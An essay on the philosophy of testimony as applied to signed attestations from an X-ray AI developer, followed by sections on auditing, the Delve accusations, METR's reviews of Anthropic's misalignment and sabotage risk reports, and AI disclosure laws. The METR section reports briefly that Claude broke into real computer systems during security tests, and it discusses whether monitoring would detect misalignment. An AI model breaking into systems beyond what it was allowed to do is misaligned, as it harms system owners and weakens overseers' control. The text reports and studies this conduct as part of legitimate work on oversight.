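When the hospital is deciding whether to buy the model, it usually has only the developer's signed statement, whereas in court it could call the radiologists and question them. Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any report that a hearer relies on, whether or not it is given in court. The philosopher David Hume called reasoning from other people's reports "necessary to human life" (quoted in *Testimony*, Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). Most philosophers agree that people learn a great deal from testimony, but they disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a particular report.

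### Reading an instrument and believing a person

Checking a hash is quite different from believing a report. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) uses two definitions from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. People form an instrument-based belief by relying on an instrument's read-out, and a testimony-based belief by relying on another speaker's testimony. A driver who reads a fuel gauge forms an instrument-based belief. The fuel in the tank moves the needle, and nobody tells the driver anything.

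The hospital is in the same position as the driver when it hashes the image files on its own computer. If the result is wrong, the program or the machine is faulty, but nobody has made a false statement. Ernest Sosa, whose account Freiman also describes, holds that people gain reason to trust an instrument when they use it and it keeps giving true results. The hospital can test its hash program this way in minutes by running it on files whose hashes it already knows.

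The developer's claim that the labels are correct is testimony. Freiman quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's view that a teller is "normatively responsible for the truth of what she asserts". If the labels are wrong, the hospital can accuse the developer of lying or carelessness, but it would make no sense to accuse a faulty fuel gauge of either.

Software logs are harder to classify because software can mislead without being broken. Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, imagines a coffee retailer paying engineers to make a car's navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. Similarly, the X-ray developer could write a logging program that omits every batch containing images from St Anne's, the hospital that refused to share its data. The log would look like a meter reading but would be false because somebody had chosen to deceive its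 readers.

In *Machine Testimony*, the law professor Andrea Roth argues that the value of machine evidence depends on the machine's own credibility when the machine itself conveys a claim, but not when it only carries a person's words, as an email program does, or helps a person observe something, as a microscope does. A machine's claim may be false by design, ambiguous, or the result of a faulty analysis. Roth also describes police computers that reported warrants as outstanding after the cases had been resolved, because nobody had removed the old entries. A consent database could mislead the hospital in the same way if nobody updates it after a patient withdraws.

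One signed file can contain several of these things:

| Entry in the developer's file | What the hospital relies on | How the entry could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hash of the image collection | Its own instrument, if it computes the hash again | The hospital's hash program is faulty |
| "Step 12,000 used these 100 images", written by the training software | An instrument that the developer built and ran | A programmer made a mistake or designed the log to mislead |
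| "Pneumonia", typed by a radiologist | The radiologist's testimony, which the file carries | The radiologist misread the image or never looked at it |
| "The labels are correct", written by the developer | The developer's testimony | The developer is mistaken or lying |

The signature covers all four entries equally, so the hospital has to sort them for itself. It can test an instrument by giving it inputs with known answers. With a person, it also has to consider what that person knew and stood to gain.

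Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can testify. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that it cannot, because nobody can hold a machine responsible for its output. They borrow Robert Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can use the parrot as a measuring instrument, but the parrot isn't committed to anything and cannot defend its squawk. In their view, a machine's output can justify a belief only once a person vouches for it.

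Nickel's answer is "proxy speech", in which law or convention makes the person or company that deploys a machine responsible for its statements. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* questions this solution because the commitments people make by speaking hold between particular speakers. Nickel also warns that a company may try to escape responsibility. For example, an airline might refuse to honour a price because its ticketing system had missed a recent increase. If the X-ray developer's server signs log entries automatically, the developer should therefore state in advance that it is responsible for everything signed with the server's key.

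### Does the hospital need reasons to believe?

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives a precise version, in which those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony and the hearer must have no undefeated defeater.

A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. A laboratory result showing that a patient labelled "pneumonia" had no pneumonia is a defeater for that label. News that the radiologist approved images without opening them is also a defeater, although it doesn't show that any particular label is wrong. Defeaters can be defeated too. If the news turns out to concern a different radiologist with the same name, the hospital can go back to trusting the labels.

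The best argument for reductionism is that if people didn't need positive reasons to believe testimony, they would be free to believe almost anything they were told. Someone who reads an anonymous blogger's claim may have no evidence against it, but believing it would still be careless. The hospital could know just as little about the X-ray developer, which also has a product to sell.

Hume's global version of reductionism holds that people are justified in believing reports because experience has taught them that reports generally match the facts. C. A. J. Coady objected that nobody has checked nearly enough reports to establish this. Most people have never confirmed for themselves what they know of history or medicine, and using one person's word to check another's is circular. Elizabeth Fricker added that "testimony in general" is too mixed a category for its overall reliability to be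 useful. For example, a developer may be nearly always right about its random seeds but often wrong about whether its patients consented.

Fricker's own view is local, meaning that the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. One objection is that a traveller in a new country can reasonably believe a stranger's directions to a hotel while knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Tim Kenyon replies that the situation supplies reasons for trust even when the speaker is unknown. This reply works well for the traveller, since strangers rarely gain anything by misdirecting people. It helps the hospital less, because a developer can gain a sale by overstating the quality of its labels.

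Another objection draws on some psychology experiments suggesting that people are poor at recognising false testimony, although other researchers dispute this. A hospital reading a signed file has even less to go on, because it cannot see the speaker's face.

The rule against reasons that rest on testimony is also very hard for an organisation to follow. The hospital's purchasing manager might rely on an auditor's report, references from other hospitals, or a sample relabelled by the hospital's own radiologist, but all of these reach her as testimony. A reductionist can answer that her reasons must eventually rest on observation, for example if she has seen that the radiologist's readings usually match later laboratory results. It seems feasible for her to check the radiologist this way, but much less feasible to check every auditor and referee.

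Non-reductionists hold that hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have a reason for doubt that has not been answered. Thomas Reid compared testimony with sight, which people trust without first proving it reliable. He thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth, to believe others, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. Tyler Burge argues more abstractly that a message a hearer can understand presumably came from a rational source, and that rational sources are, other things being equal, sources of truth. The weakness of this argument for the hospital's purposes is that a rational seller may have a good reason to deceive.

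In Jennifer Lackey's main counterexample, aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and describes tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the story, but also no idea whether the aliens tell the truth, write fiction, or use these words as English speakers do. Lackey concludes that believing the notebook would be irrational. Some non-reductionists, including Goldberg and David Henderson, reply that a hearer must also watch for defeaters. Their position therefore permits less gullibility, but someone could watch carefully for warning signs in the notebook and find none.

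The hospital could easily lose its right to believe the developer. The developer's financial interest might be a defeater, although it cannot be one for everything a seller says, since a shopkeeper has no reason to lie about the shop's closing time. Audits have also found many wrong labels in widely used datasets, which gives the hospital independent grounds for doubt. A non-reductionist who knew this would want to hear more before believing that all 100,000 labels were correct.

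On Lackey's hybrid view, the speaker must in fact be reliable, but the hearer needs only enough positive reasons to make relying on the speaker not irrational. This explains a pair of cases from Goldberg. Wilma knows Fred to be reliable, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one case Fred knows this. In the other he makes it up, and it happens to be true. Wilma has equally good grounds in both cases, but she seems to know where Barney was only in the first. Goldberg's explanation, as Gerken describes it in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, is that the reliability of a hearer's belief depends partly on what went on in the speaker's mind. In *Testimonial reliance*, Goldberg (2022) further argues that theories concerned only with the hearer miss important features of relying on someone's word.

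The main objection comes from a case where the hearer cannot tell a reliable speaker from an unreliable one. Suppose two developers with equally good reputations send the hospital identical attestations. One compared its labels with laboratory results, while the other paid a contractor who guessed. If the speaker's actual reliability matters, the hospital is justified in believing one developer and not the other, though it has no reason to prefer either. Many people find that result hard to accept. The hospital also cannot tell from its own files whether it meets Lackey's conditions.

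### What a valid signature is a reason to believe

For a reductionist, a valid signature is a positive reason to believe that the developer made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but it isn't by itself a reason to think the developer is reliable about labels. In the earlier example where every developer signed, a valid signature left the probability of good labels at 0.80.

The signature does let the hospital use its existing reasons to trust the developer. Suppose the hospital has checked 20 of the developer's earlier claims about labels against its own samples, and 19 held up. That record supports a new claim only if the same developer made it, which the signature shows. If the developer is unknown, the hospital has no such record to use.

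A non-reductionist would give the signature a different role. On this view, the hospital is entitled to believe the developer unless it has a reason not to, such as the possibility that the statement was forged. A valid signature removes that worry. An invalid one is a defeater for the belief that the developer made the statement, but it doesn't show whether the labels are right. The hospital might also become suspicious if a developer that always signs its statements sent one unsigned.

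On Lackey's view, the hospital, as hearer, needs a modest reason to believe the statement, and the speaker must be reliable. A signature can supply part of that reason, but signing a statement doesn't by itself make the speaker reliable.

### A developer that repeats what its vendor said

Now suppose the developer bought its labelled images from a data vendor and never checked the labels. The vendor said they were correct, so the developer signs a statement that they are.

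According to the transmission view, a hearer can know something on the basis of a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows it too. Its defenders compare testimony with memory, since people cannot remember what they never knew. On this view, if the vendor knows that the labels are correct and tells the developer, the developer can come to know it and tell the hospital. But if the vendor guessed, the hospital cannot come to know from the developer's testimony that the labels are correct, even if every label happens to be right and every company in the chain has signed.

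Lackey's counterexample is Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who doesn't believe that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She has read the textbooks and teaches her class what they contain, and her pupils believe her. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, even though Stella's disbelief keeps her from knowing it herself.

The developer could employ someone like Stella, such as a compliance officer who wrongly distrusts all pathology reports but whose job is to copy the vendor's pathology-based labels accurately and sign for them. If Lackey is right, the hospital can learn from the officer's statement that a patient had a tumour, even though the officer doesn't believe it, because the statement is reliable. It is based on a sound laboratory test, and the officer copied the result accurately. A defender of transmission might reply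 that the knowledge comes from the pathologist and the officer only passes it on. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that much recent work tries to find a version of the transmission view that withstands such cases.

Stella's case doesn't help the developer whose vendor guessed, because that developer's statement has no reliable source. Both sides can agree that the hospital would have a true belief by luck, though they disagree about whether the signer must believe the statement. This suggests that the hospital should ask what the labels were based on before asking how sincerely the developer believes in them.

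In another of Lackey's cases, an eye doctor tells Persia that her eye drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. He is wrong this time. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park, and later tells her friend Fred. Persia's belief isn't justified, because the warning is a defeater, a reason for her to doubt what she saw. Fred knows nothing of the warning and has good reason to trust her, so Lackey thinks Fred comes to know there was a badger.

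A developer might similarly ignore an engineer's mistaken warning that the vendor's labels were corrupt. If the labels had a sound source, then on Lackey's view the hospital could learn from the signed statement that they were correct, because nobody had told it about the warning. The hospital would still want to hear about such warnings, because it cannot know in advance which ones are mistaken.

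A knowledgeable speaker isn't always enough to give the hearer knowledge either. In another case, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Lackey denies that Quinn knows this, because Quinn would have believed it even with overwhelming evidence that Kevin was lying. A purchasing system that accepts every validly signed claim has the same fault, because it would go on accepting the false ones after the laboratory results had come in.

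Companies cannot avoid repeating what others have told them. Lackey argues that experts should not flatly assert something in their field that they know only at second hand. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reply that the division of labour in science makes such assertions inevitable and frequent. They are probably right about scientific practice, but a company can write "our vendor reports that the labels are correct" in an attestation. That would direct the hospital to the vendor, which might know whether they are.

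### Whom does a public attestation assure?

The theories so far mostly treat a speaker's word as a source of information. Supporters of the assurance view think this leaves out what is special about telling someone something. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Richard Moran distinguishes believing the speaker from merely believing the statement. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman separates telling a person something from asserting it in that person's presence. A speaker who tells someone something invites that person's trust and takes on responsibility for its truth.

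Supporters argue that this responsibility gives the hearer a reason for belief that is not evidence. A fingerprint in an ice-cream shop is evidence that someone was there, even if they left it by accident, but nobody can give an assurance by accident. By the same reasoning, a leaked email from an engineer saying the labels look fine is evidence about the labels. When the developer signs a statement for the hospital, it also offers to answer for the claim.

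Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony* explains one of the main arguments for the view. Suppose Frost tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library, and a third person challenges the friend to justify this. The friend can answer "Frost told me" and leave Frost to defend the claim. If the friend had inferred it from the library catalogue, he would have to defend the inference himself. Similarly, if someone asked a hospital manager why she thought the labels were correct, she could refer them to the developer.

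But irresponsible people give assurances too. In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt reads Moran as saying that an assurance gives the hearer a reason to believe, and that the speaker's sincerity and care determine whether the reason is a good one. Schmitt thinks this weakens Moran's comparison with promising. A thoughtless promise to weed the garden is still binding, whereas a thoughtless assurance that it will rain is a poor reason to expect rain. The developer's willingness to take responsibility may give the hospital someone to complain to without making the labels any more likely to be correct.

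Lackey's eavesdropper example makes the same point. A friend tells you that the ice-cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. You and Evelyn know the same things about the friend and are equally good at judging what people say. Only you received an assurance, but Evelyn seems to have just as good a reason to believe that the shop is open, so the assurance seems to have added nothing to your reason.

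Hinchman replies that a good speaker adjusts what she says to the hearer's needs. In an example that Nickel discusses, Henrik asks Serena whether some leftovers are safe to eat. Henrik has recently had food poisoning and needs a stricter standard than Serena would use for herself. If Serena takes this into account when she answers, her assurance gives him more than reading her private opinion with a brain scanner would.

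Whom a developer addresses could matter for claims about datasets. The developer might tell a university laboratory that a dataset's labels are "accurate", knowing that the laboratory can tolerate a 5% error rate. A hospital that overhears this and needs an error rate below 1% would be unwise to rely on it. But if the hospital knew which standard the developer had in mind, it could judge the statement as well as the laboratory could. In *Assurance and Warrant*, Hinchman (2014) acknowledges that earlier assurance theories had not adequately explained why the way a speaker addresses someone should affect the hearer's justification, and sets out to explain it.

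A public attestation makes the problem harder because it may have no particular addressee. When the developer posts a signed statement on its website, the hospital might be one of the parties the developer is assuring, or it might be in Evelyn's position. In later work, Hinchman proposes that people should assert something only when they could give a potential addressee sufficient grounds to believe it. On that standard, a developer should not publish "the labels are correct" unless it could give the hospitals likely to read the claim sufficient grounds to believe it.

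Some versions of the view avoid the problem by basing the hearer's entitlement on the rules that govern all assertion, which any reader may rely on. Other versions require an addressee, and the developer can name one in the attestation with a line such as "for hospitals screening adult patients, with at most 1% of labels wrong". The hospital could also ask the developer to sign a fresh copy addressed to it. This would settle whom the developer was assuring and what standard it had accepted, and each would be useful to know even for someone who rejects the assurance view.

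### When a company signs, who knows?

The developer's sentence about its X-ray model combines information from several departments. Engineers know which images the program used, the clinical team knows who labelled them, lawyers have the consent forms, and testers measured the 95%. Perhaps no employee believes the whole sentence until the company publishes it.

Philosophers discuss a similar case involving the United Nations Population Commission, which had 47 members. Suppose its report states that the population rose in North America, stayed level in Central America and fell in South America. Different members established each part without comparing results. Nobody therefore knew the combined claim before the report came out, but the commission still seems to have testified to it.

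If testimony only transmits knowledge, and no member of the group had this knowledge, it is hard to see how readers could gain it. John Hardwig responded by accepting that groups themselves can know things. Paul Faulkner denies that group testimony implies group minds. He holds that readers can learn from a group if it has, or can get, evidence that supports its statement. Lackey holds that whether readers can learn from a group depends on whether its statement is reliable.

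The last two views could disagree about the X-ray developer. Suppose the only employee who compared the labels with laboratory results has left, and the company has deleted her records but still repeats her conclusion. On Faulkner's view, the hospital may no longer be able to learn from the company that the labels are correct, because the company has lost the evidence. On Lackey's view, it still could if the comparison was sound and the company repeated the result accurately. The hospital would have trouble establishing either without the records, so Faulkner's condition is more useful to ask about.

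Combining departments' reports can also produce a false statement even when every department has told the truth. The lawyers may have checked the consent forms for version 1 of the dataset, while the engineers trained on version 2, which contained 5,000 new images. Both reports are accurate, but the combined claim, "we trained only on images from patients who consented," may be false. Integrity attestations can reveal the mismatch if each team signs its claim together with the hash of the dataset it checked or trained on, because the hospital can then see that the hashes differ.

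### Long chains of experts

Hardwig's best-known paper, *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), concerns people who rely on experts whose evidence they cannot assess. He argued that a layperson can have good reason to believe a claim by having good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe it. Experts rely on one another in the same way. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so they could get the result only by relying on each other.

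The hospital's chain of testimony may run through the developer, a vendor, a clinic and a radiologist. Hardwig's argument gives the hospital a reason to accept such a chain, but how much it can rely on the chain depends on how far it can trust each link. If each of the four links is reliable 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is reliable only about 81% of the time. The hospital can shorten the chain by getting the radiologists' signed readings directly, which removes the risk that the vendor or the developer misreported them.

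It is also unclear how far the hospital should set aside its own judgment. Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's word replaces the hearer's other reasons on the subject. Critics such as Lackey object that this would justify believing a generally reliable pastor who says that women are inferior to men. These critics treat an authority's word as one strong reason to weigh alongside the others. If 30 labels look wrong to the hospital's own radiologist, the critics' approach seems safer. The developer's experts may know more about the images than she does, but her doubts are still evidence and show which images someone should check.

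The hospital should also check the evidence behind any agreement between experts, because they can reach the same conclusion for conflicting reasons. In one example, two detectives each report that a theft had exactly one culprit, but one has evidence that only Steph did it and the other that only Seth did. Similarly, two auditors could both report that exactly one of the developer's three labelling teams was unreliable while blaming different teams. The hospital would notice this only if the auditors signed their detailed findings as well as their conclusions.

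### Where the choice of theory matters

The three main theories of when a hearer may believe a speaker give these answers on whether the hospital is justified in believing that the labels are correct:

| Situation | Reductionism | Non-reductionism | Lackey's hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is careful but unknown, and the hospital has no evidence for or against it | No | Yes | No, unless the hospital finds at least a modest positive reason |
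| The hospital has seen the developer proved right many times, but this time the developer invented the labels | Yes, until the hospital finds out | Yes, until the hospital finds out | No, because this statement has no reliable source |
| The developer has a good record, but a random sample of these labels is full of errors | No | No | No |

According to all three, the hospital should stop believing the developer's claim when a sound relabelling test contradicts it, even if the signature is valid. Checking a hash doesn't require any of the three.

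The dispute matters less when the developer's claim is easy to check. Non-reductionism allows the hospital to believe the unknown developer, but does not require it to stop asking questions. If a radiologist can relabel 300 images in a few days, the hospital can get the positive reason for belief that a reductionist requires. It can also act without deciding whether to believe the developer, for instance by testing the model on its own patients before doctors rely on it.

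The choice matters much more for consent, because the hospital often has no way to reach the patients. A reductionist would say the hospital should not believe the developer until it supplies better evidence than its word, such as an independent auditor's interviews with a random sample of patients. A non-reductionist would say the hospital may believe the developer until a complaint or other warning appears. Reductionism seems the better policy here, because the developer wrote the statement to make a sale, the hospital cannot watch for the signs of dishonesty it might notice in a conversation, and patients who never understood the consent form may not know they have anything to complain about.

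## Who checks the attester

An independent auditor could give the hospital a reason to believe the developer's claims beyond the developer's own assurances. But the auditor's report is testimony too, so the hospital has to ask how she reached her conclusion, who paid her, and what she would lose by being wrong. Accountants have been paid to give opinions on other people's statements for more than a century, and they have rules covering all three questions.

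### What makes an outside check worth having

The auditor should gain nothing from a favourable result. In practice, the developer chooses and pays her, just as companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, so the rules for accountants mainly restrict other ties to the client. An auditor may not make management decisions for a client or argue its case, and she must avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest. If she wrote the instructions for the X-ray developer's radiologists, someone else should report on how well those instructions worked.

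She should also draw the sample of images herself, see original records instead of summaries, and be able to question staff without their manager in the room. She needs a published standard to measure against, such as "at most 1% of our labels conflict with a laboratory result".

Accountants also state how much work lies behind an opinion. For "reasonable assurance", the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong opinion unlikely, and states that the claim is right in all important respects. "Limited assurance" takes less work, mostly questions and comparisons, and the auditor states only that she found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong. The difference in the strength of evidence can be large. Two auditors who each relabel a random sample of images could both truthfully report finding no errors, but the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be near 1% for a sample of 300 and near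 10% for a sample of 30.

Finally, a careless auditor should have something to lose, and whether she does depends on who can sue her. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), a lender sued the accountants who had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet. The lender had relied on the certificate, but the importer was insolvent. New York's highest court held that the lender could recover for fraud but not for carelessness alone, because accountants might otherwise owe damages to anyone who happened to read a certificate. Many American courts have since allowed claims by readers whom the auditor knew would rely on her work. The hospital should therefore ask the auditor to name it in her report.

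### Procedures on paper and in practice

Suppose the developer has a written rule that two radiologists read each image separately and a third settles disagreements. An auditor can confirm that the rule exists by reading it. She can check whether staff followed it by drawing 300 images and looking for two signed readings of each, made far enough apart for someone to have examined the image. To check whether the labels are right, she needs new readings or laboratory results. A developer can pass the first check and fail the second, or pass both and still have bad labels because the radiologists were poorly trained.

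Buyers easily mistake one kind of check for another. American software companies commonly show customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on their security measures. A Type 1 report covers whether the company had suitable measures on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the measures worked as described over a period, usually several months. A clean Type 2 report on the X-ray developer gives the hospital reason to think that outsiders could not easily reach the images, but no evidence for the developer's claims about pneumonia.

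### The accusations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar certificates. It advertised speed, and in July 2025 it raised $32 million. In March 2026, after a spreadsheet with links to clients' audit reports leaked, an anonymous customer called deepdelver accused the company of fraud in a piece titled *Delve*.

Delve allegedly gave clients forms it had already filled in, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and clients had only to click "accept". A public page reportedly listed the client's security measures before the client had done any work. Delve then allegedly wrote the auditor's tests and conclusions itself, and audit firms signed them without a real review. Of 494 leaked reports, 493 were said to be nearly identical.

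Deepdelver, who is not a neutral source, says Delve denied the accusations when clients asked about them and blamed jealous competitors. The post is an accusation, not a finding by a court or regulator. Deepdelver also admits that their own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. The admission lends the account some credibility, since people seldom invent such things about themselves, but the conduct it describes also gives deepdelver a motive to blame Delve.

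How much the similar reports prove depends on which parts match. Auditors use standard wording for the rules they apply, so two honest reports can share many pages. Matching descriptions of what the auditor tested and found would be much harder to explain innocently. Deepdelver also recalls Delve's assurance that its clients' auditors had never flagged an issue. If honest auditors raised an issue in only one audit out of 50, the chance of 300 audits without one would be about 1 in 400. Delve could answer that its software made clients fix every problem before the auditor arrived, and a buyer could test this by asking to see the fixes.

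A digital signature on one of these reports would have shown that the audit firm issued it and that nobody had changed it since. Both would be true even if every accusation is correct. A customer might also have counted Delve's public security page and the auditor's report as two sources, although according to deepdelver, Delve wrote both.

Signed records of the work could have been more useful than a signature on the result. If the platform had timestamped each draft and each piece of evidence as it arrived, anyone with the records could see whether the auditor's conclusion was written before the evidence arrived. That would come close to settling the main accusation either way. A buyer who wants this protection should ask for the auditor's own records, showing which items she chose and when she examined them, because a company that writes the conclusions can also write a plausible summary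 of the tests.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers have begun to let outsiders review claims that are harder to check than a password policy. Anthropic publishes reports on the chance that its models will cause a catastrophe. In August 2026 it rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, as low. In February it had rated that risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its argument in eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment, but that review was not independent.

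METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, supplied an outside review. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but their main reason differed from Anthropic's. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

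How long the conclusion holds depends on why the risk is low. If the reason is good training, a more capable model trained the same way might also be safe. But if the risk is low because the models have limited ability, every improvement weakens the case, and readers can soon learn little about the models in use from a signed copy of the July rating.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. They had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the public version would conclude.

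Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. An unused veto still matters, because if a company would block a hostile review, outsiders will see only the friendly ones. Similarly, a developer could run ten relabelling tests and publish only one that passed. METR disclosed the veto, which at least lets readers allow for it.

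METR had already shown in May that a reviewer can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evidence was mainly a survey of 16 employees. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had agreed, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed. METR (2026) also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR wrote a second review to reflect corrections Anthropic planned, but recommends that readers use the first, which covers the report as Anthropic originally presented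 it.

The access has varied a good deal. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. It gave METR more access in autumn 2026 for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

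With more access, METR could disagree in more detail. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. One of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with that figure, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

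Readers still have to take much of METR's own conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it printed a table of what it could and could not discuss. This much disclosure is a sensible minimum for any audit that involves trade secrets, and the hospital should want the same from an auditor who has seen patients' records.

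Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to be believed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw. He also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank has no power to remove its supervisors.

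METR's autumn reviews, published after Gyges wrote, answer part of this. An evaluator that wanted only to please would not have called the report far from adequate. The objection about authority remains, because METR can publish criticism but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

Even a reviewer without power can help a company learn more about itself. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in good faith three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of the model's work. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

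### What the law requires, and who checks it

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The summary must include, among other things, the data's sources, whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted works, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The law would apply to a medical chatbot but probably not to the X-ray model, which only classifies images.

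The law gives no agency the job of checking these summaries. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to enforce it under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens can sue only if they lost money because a disclosure was missing or false, and they cannot collect the penalties. But a developer that describes its data fully may give copyright owners evidence for much larger claims. Shen and colleagues conclude that some developers may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law.

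The European Union has a stronger version. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary on a standard template, and since August 2026 the European Commission can fine them. Shen and colleagues put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, 3% is €30 million, and California would have to prove about 12,000 violations to collect a similar sum.

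However, a large fine for failing to publish a summary does not ensure that a published summary is true. Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the distance between a disclosure rule and the means of enforcing it. Officials cannot confirm most entries in a summary by querying the model, and few government agencies employ people who could examine the data. A regulator may have to wait until a data owner, a worker or a competitor complains.

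AI policymakers often cite food nutrition labels as a model, but Shen and colleagues treat their history as a warning. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later gave up such sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors can sue, but lawsuits are slow and uncertain. The juice company POM Wonderful won the right to sue Coca-Cola in the Supreme Court in 2014 but lost before a jury two years later, though Shen and colleagues count the case as a success.

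Food labels are easier to check than claims about training data, because anyone can buy a carton of juice and send it to a laboratory. The hospital can buy the X-ray model but still can't examine its training images. Labels can also be true but useless. After American law required companies to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies risked less by declaring it than by leaving it out. An AI developer could likewise write that its data "may include personal and copyrighted material", which would protect the developer but give readers almost no information.

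Newer rules deal more with the largest developers' safety practices than with whether their training claims are true. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A developer could publish a complete framework that doesn't cover its labels or consent forms.

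Illinois's law is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Federal officials have so far relied on promises. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should measure.

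These auditors will need checking too. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 that inspects and can punish the firms that audit American public companies. The White House commitments would be much stronger if a similar body could examine an AI auditor's files to see whether she had done the work.

### Holding a developer to its words

Even where enforcement is weak, a signed attestation can make it easier by recording what the developer claimed and when. A company that posts a summary of its data on a web page can rewrite the page after a complaint arrives. If it signed the summary and registered the hash with an outside timestamp, the hospital can keep a copy and prove in court which version it relied on. This helps most with claims that a seller sends privately to a buyer. For a public advertisement, an archived copy may be enough, and the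 FTC didn't need a signature to pursue Workado over its claim of 98% accuracy.

Attestations could also help with secret evidence. When a developer publishes a redacted report, it could also publish the hash of the full version. The developer could then no longer change its private account to fit later events, and a court that obtained the full report could confirm that it was the one the outside reviewers had read. If the developer built a Merkle tree from the paragraphs, adding a secret random value to each, it could release a single paragraph years later and prove that the original contained it.

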